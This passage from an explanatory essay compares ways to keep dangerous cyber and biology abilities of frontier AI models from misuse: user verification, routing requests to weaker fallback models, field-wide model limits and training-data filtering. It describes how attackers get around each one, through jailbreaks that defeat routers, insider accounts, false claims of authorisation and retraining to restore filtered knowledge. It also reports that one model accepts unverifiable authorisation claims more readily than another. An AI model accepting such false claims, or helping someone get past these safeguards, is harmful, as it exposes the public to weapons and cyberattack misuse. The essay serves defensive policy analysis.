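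Insiders are harder to stop because the check is supposed to admit them. The two higher tiers require background checks, which can reveal a criminal record but can't be used to predict what an employee will do. Anthropic therefore keeps data from the programme by default and has people review automated flags. These measures are better at catching a long campaign than at preventing one harmful answer.

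Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify slightly more readily than Opus 5 does. A verified tester who falsely says that a client approved an attack therefore faces both looser classifiers and a model that is slightly more likely to accept the claim.

### A weaker model for a whole field

Another option is to give everyone in a risky field a weaker model. If a biology laboratory's accounts can use only Opus, no classifier has to distinguish vaccine work from weapons work, and a harmful request from the laboratory can't reach Fable. Anthropic came close to this policy in the summer of 2026, when it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus models.

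An attacker can avoid the limit by opening an ordinary account and not mentioning biology, so the developer still needs a classifier on every other account. A classifier that sorts by subject may block as many harmless questions as Fable's did at launch. The developer could remove routing errors completely only by withholding the strong model from everyone, on every subject.

How much honest researchers lose depends on the gap between the models. Anthropic published these scores for Mythos and for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off:

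| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

The same gap measures what an honest user loses and what an attacker is denied. In protein design the gap is only 2.5 points, so on this evidence a switch to Opus 5.5 would take little away from researchers and add little protection. But the test covers just one skill, and the gap may be wider in work that matters more to someone building a weapon.

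New versions of a developer's weaker model can also match or surpass its restricted models. Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, although Mythos 5.1 was restricted to vetted users when it came out in September. In the earlier generation, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations. A developer that uses its second-best model as the safe option has to keep checking what that model can do, put safeguards on it too, or keep an older one in service. Anthropic does some of each, and still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

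### Why a weaker fallback doesn't help with a miss

A fallback limits the harm only from requests the router flags, because the strong model still answers the ones it misses. If *r* is recall, the expected harm from a restricted request is

*r* × *h*(weak) + (1 − *r*) × *h*(strong)

where *h* is the harm each model's answer would do. Take the earlier invented values of 100 for the weak model and 1,000 for the strong one:

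| Recall | Harm from flagged requests | Harm from misses | Total | Total if the weak model's harm is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 109 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 145 |
| 0% (a working jailbreak) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the router has 99% recall, most of the remaining harm comes from requests it handled correctly, so a weaker fallback is well worth having. But the fallback does nothing against someone with a reliable jailbreak, the person the developer most wants to stop.

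The weak model can also do harm. Anthropic's automated attacker completed more than half of its offensive tasks against Opus 4.8, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates the case when it reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives from Fable.

### Removing the knowledge in training

A developer can't enforce routing or identity checks after publishing a model's weights, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. GovAI classifies training data filtering as a model-level safeguard, and access control and monitoring as deployment-level safeguards. A downloaded copy keeps only the model-level safeguards, and someone with the weights can try to undo those by training the model further.

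In October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights the following month.

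One likely reason for the modest effect is that a model can learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary programming. O'Shei argues that finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. If so, deleting texts about attacks won't remove the ability to hack, and deleting enough programming material to remove it would ruin the model for honest work such as the refund change.

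Dangerous biology may depend more on specific facts, which makes it a better candidate for removal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. A list of suspicious terms flagged documents, and a classifier then judged them. The researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had usually failed within a few dozen. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

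That is good evidence that removal can last, but the attack used little computing power. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which one modern AI chip can do in less than a day. A well-funded group could do much more training if it had enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool may look up what its developer removed.

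Results vary with the method and the size of the model. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtering reduced a model's accuracy above random guessing on questions about weapons of mass destruction by only a third. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At their largest model size, training on the filtered data would have taken about 7,000 times as much computation to reach an unfiltered model's medical ability. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their models were far smaller than Fable or Kimi.

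Filtering training data also relies on classification, so it makes mistakes. But the filtering happens before the model is released, when there is time to check the classifier's decisions and no attacker is rewording each document until it passes. The disadvantage is that a mistake affects every user. If the filter removes useful virology, the model lacks that knowledge even when a verified vaccine researcher needs it. The developer would have to train another model for verified users, an expense that Anthropic avoids by giving Fable and Mythos the same weights.

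### How the options compare with routing

| Approach | What gets through | Effect on honest users | Main cost | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing each request | Misses, answered by the strong model | False alarms get a weaker answer or none | Running and retuning classifiers | People whose normal work resembles misuse |
| Verifying users | Attackers who pass, stolen accounts, insiders | Some fail the check or never apply | Reviews, account security, stored data | Many individuals, small firms and foreign users |
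| A weaker model for a field | Whatever the weaker model can do, and attackers who hide their field | Everyone in the field gets weaker answers | Lost research and defensive work | The whole field |
| Removal in training | Abilities that survive, and facts the agent can look up | Useful knowledge may go too | Filtering, and perhaps a second model | Everyone who needs the knowledge, verified or not |

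These approaches work better together, because an attacker who defeats one may still be stopped by another. Someone who used a jailbreak to get past Fable's router would be able to extract less if the developer had also removed the most dangerous biology from its training data. Classifiers that block extortion still apply to a stolen Red Team account. How to combine the approaches depends on how many honest people need the restricted knowledge. In cybersecurity, thousands of defenders need to test exploits, and removal has so far left most of the ability intact, so verification is more useful. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so the case for removal is much stronger there, with a separate model for the few laboratories that do need it.
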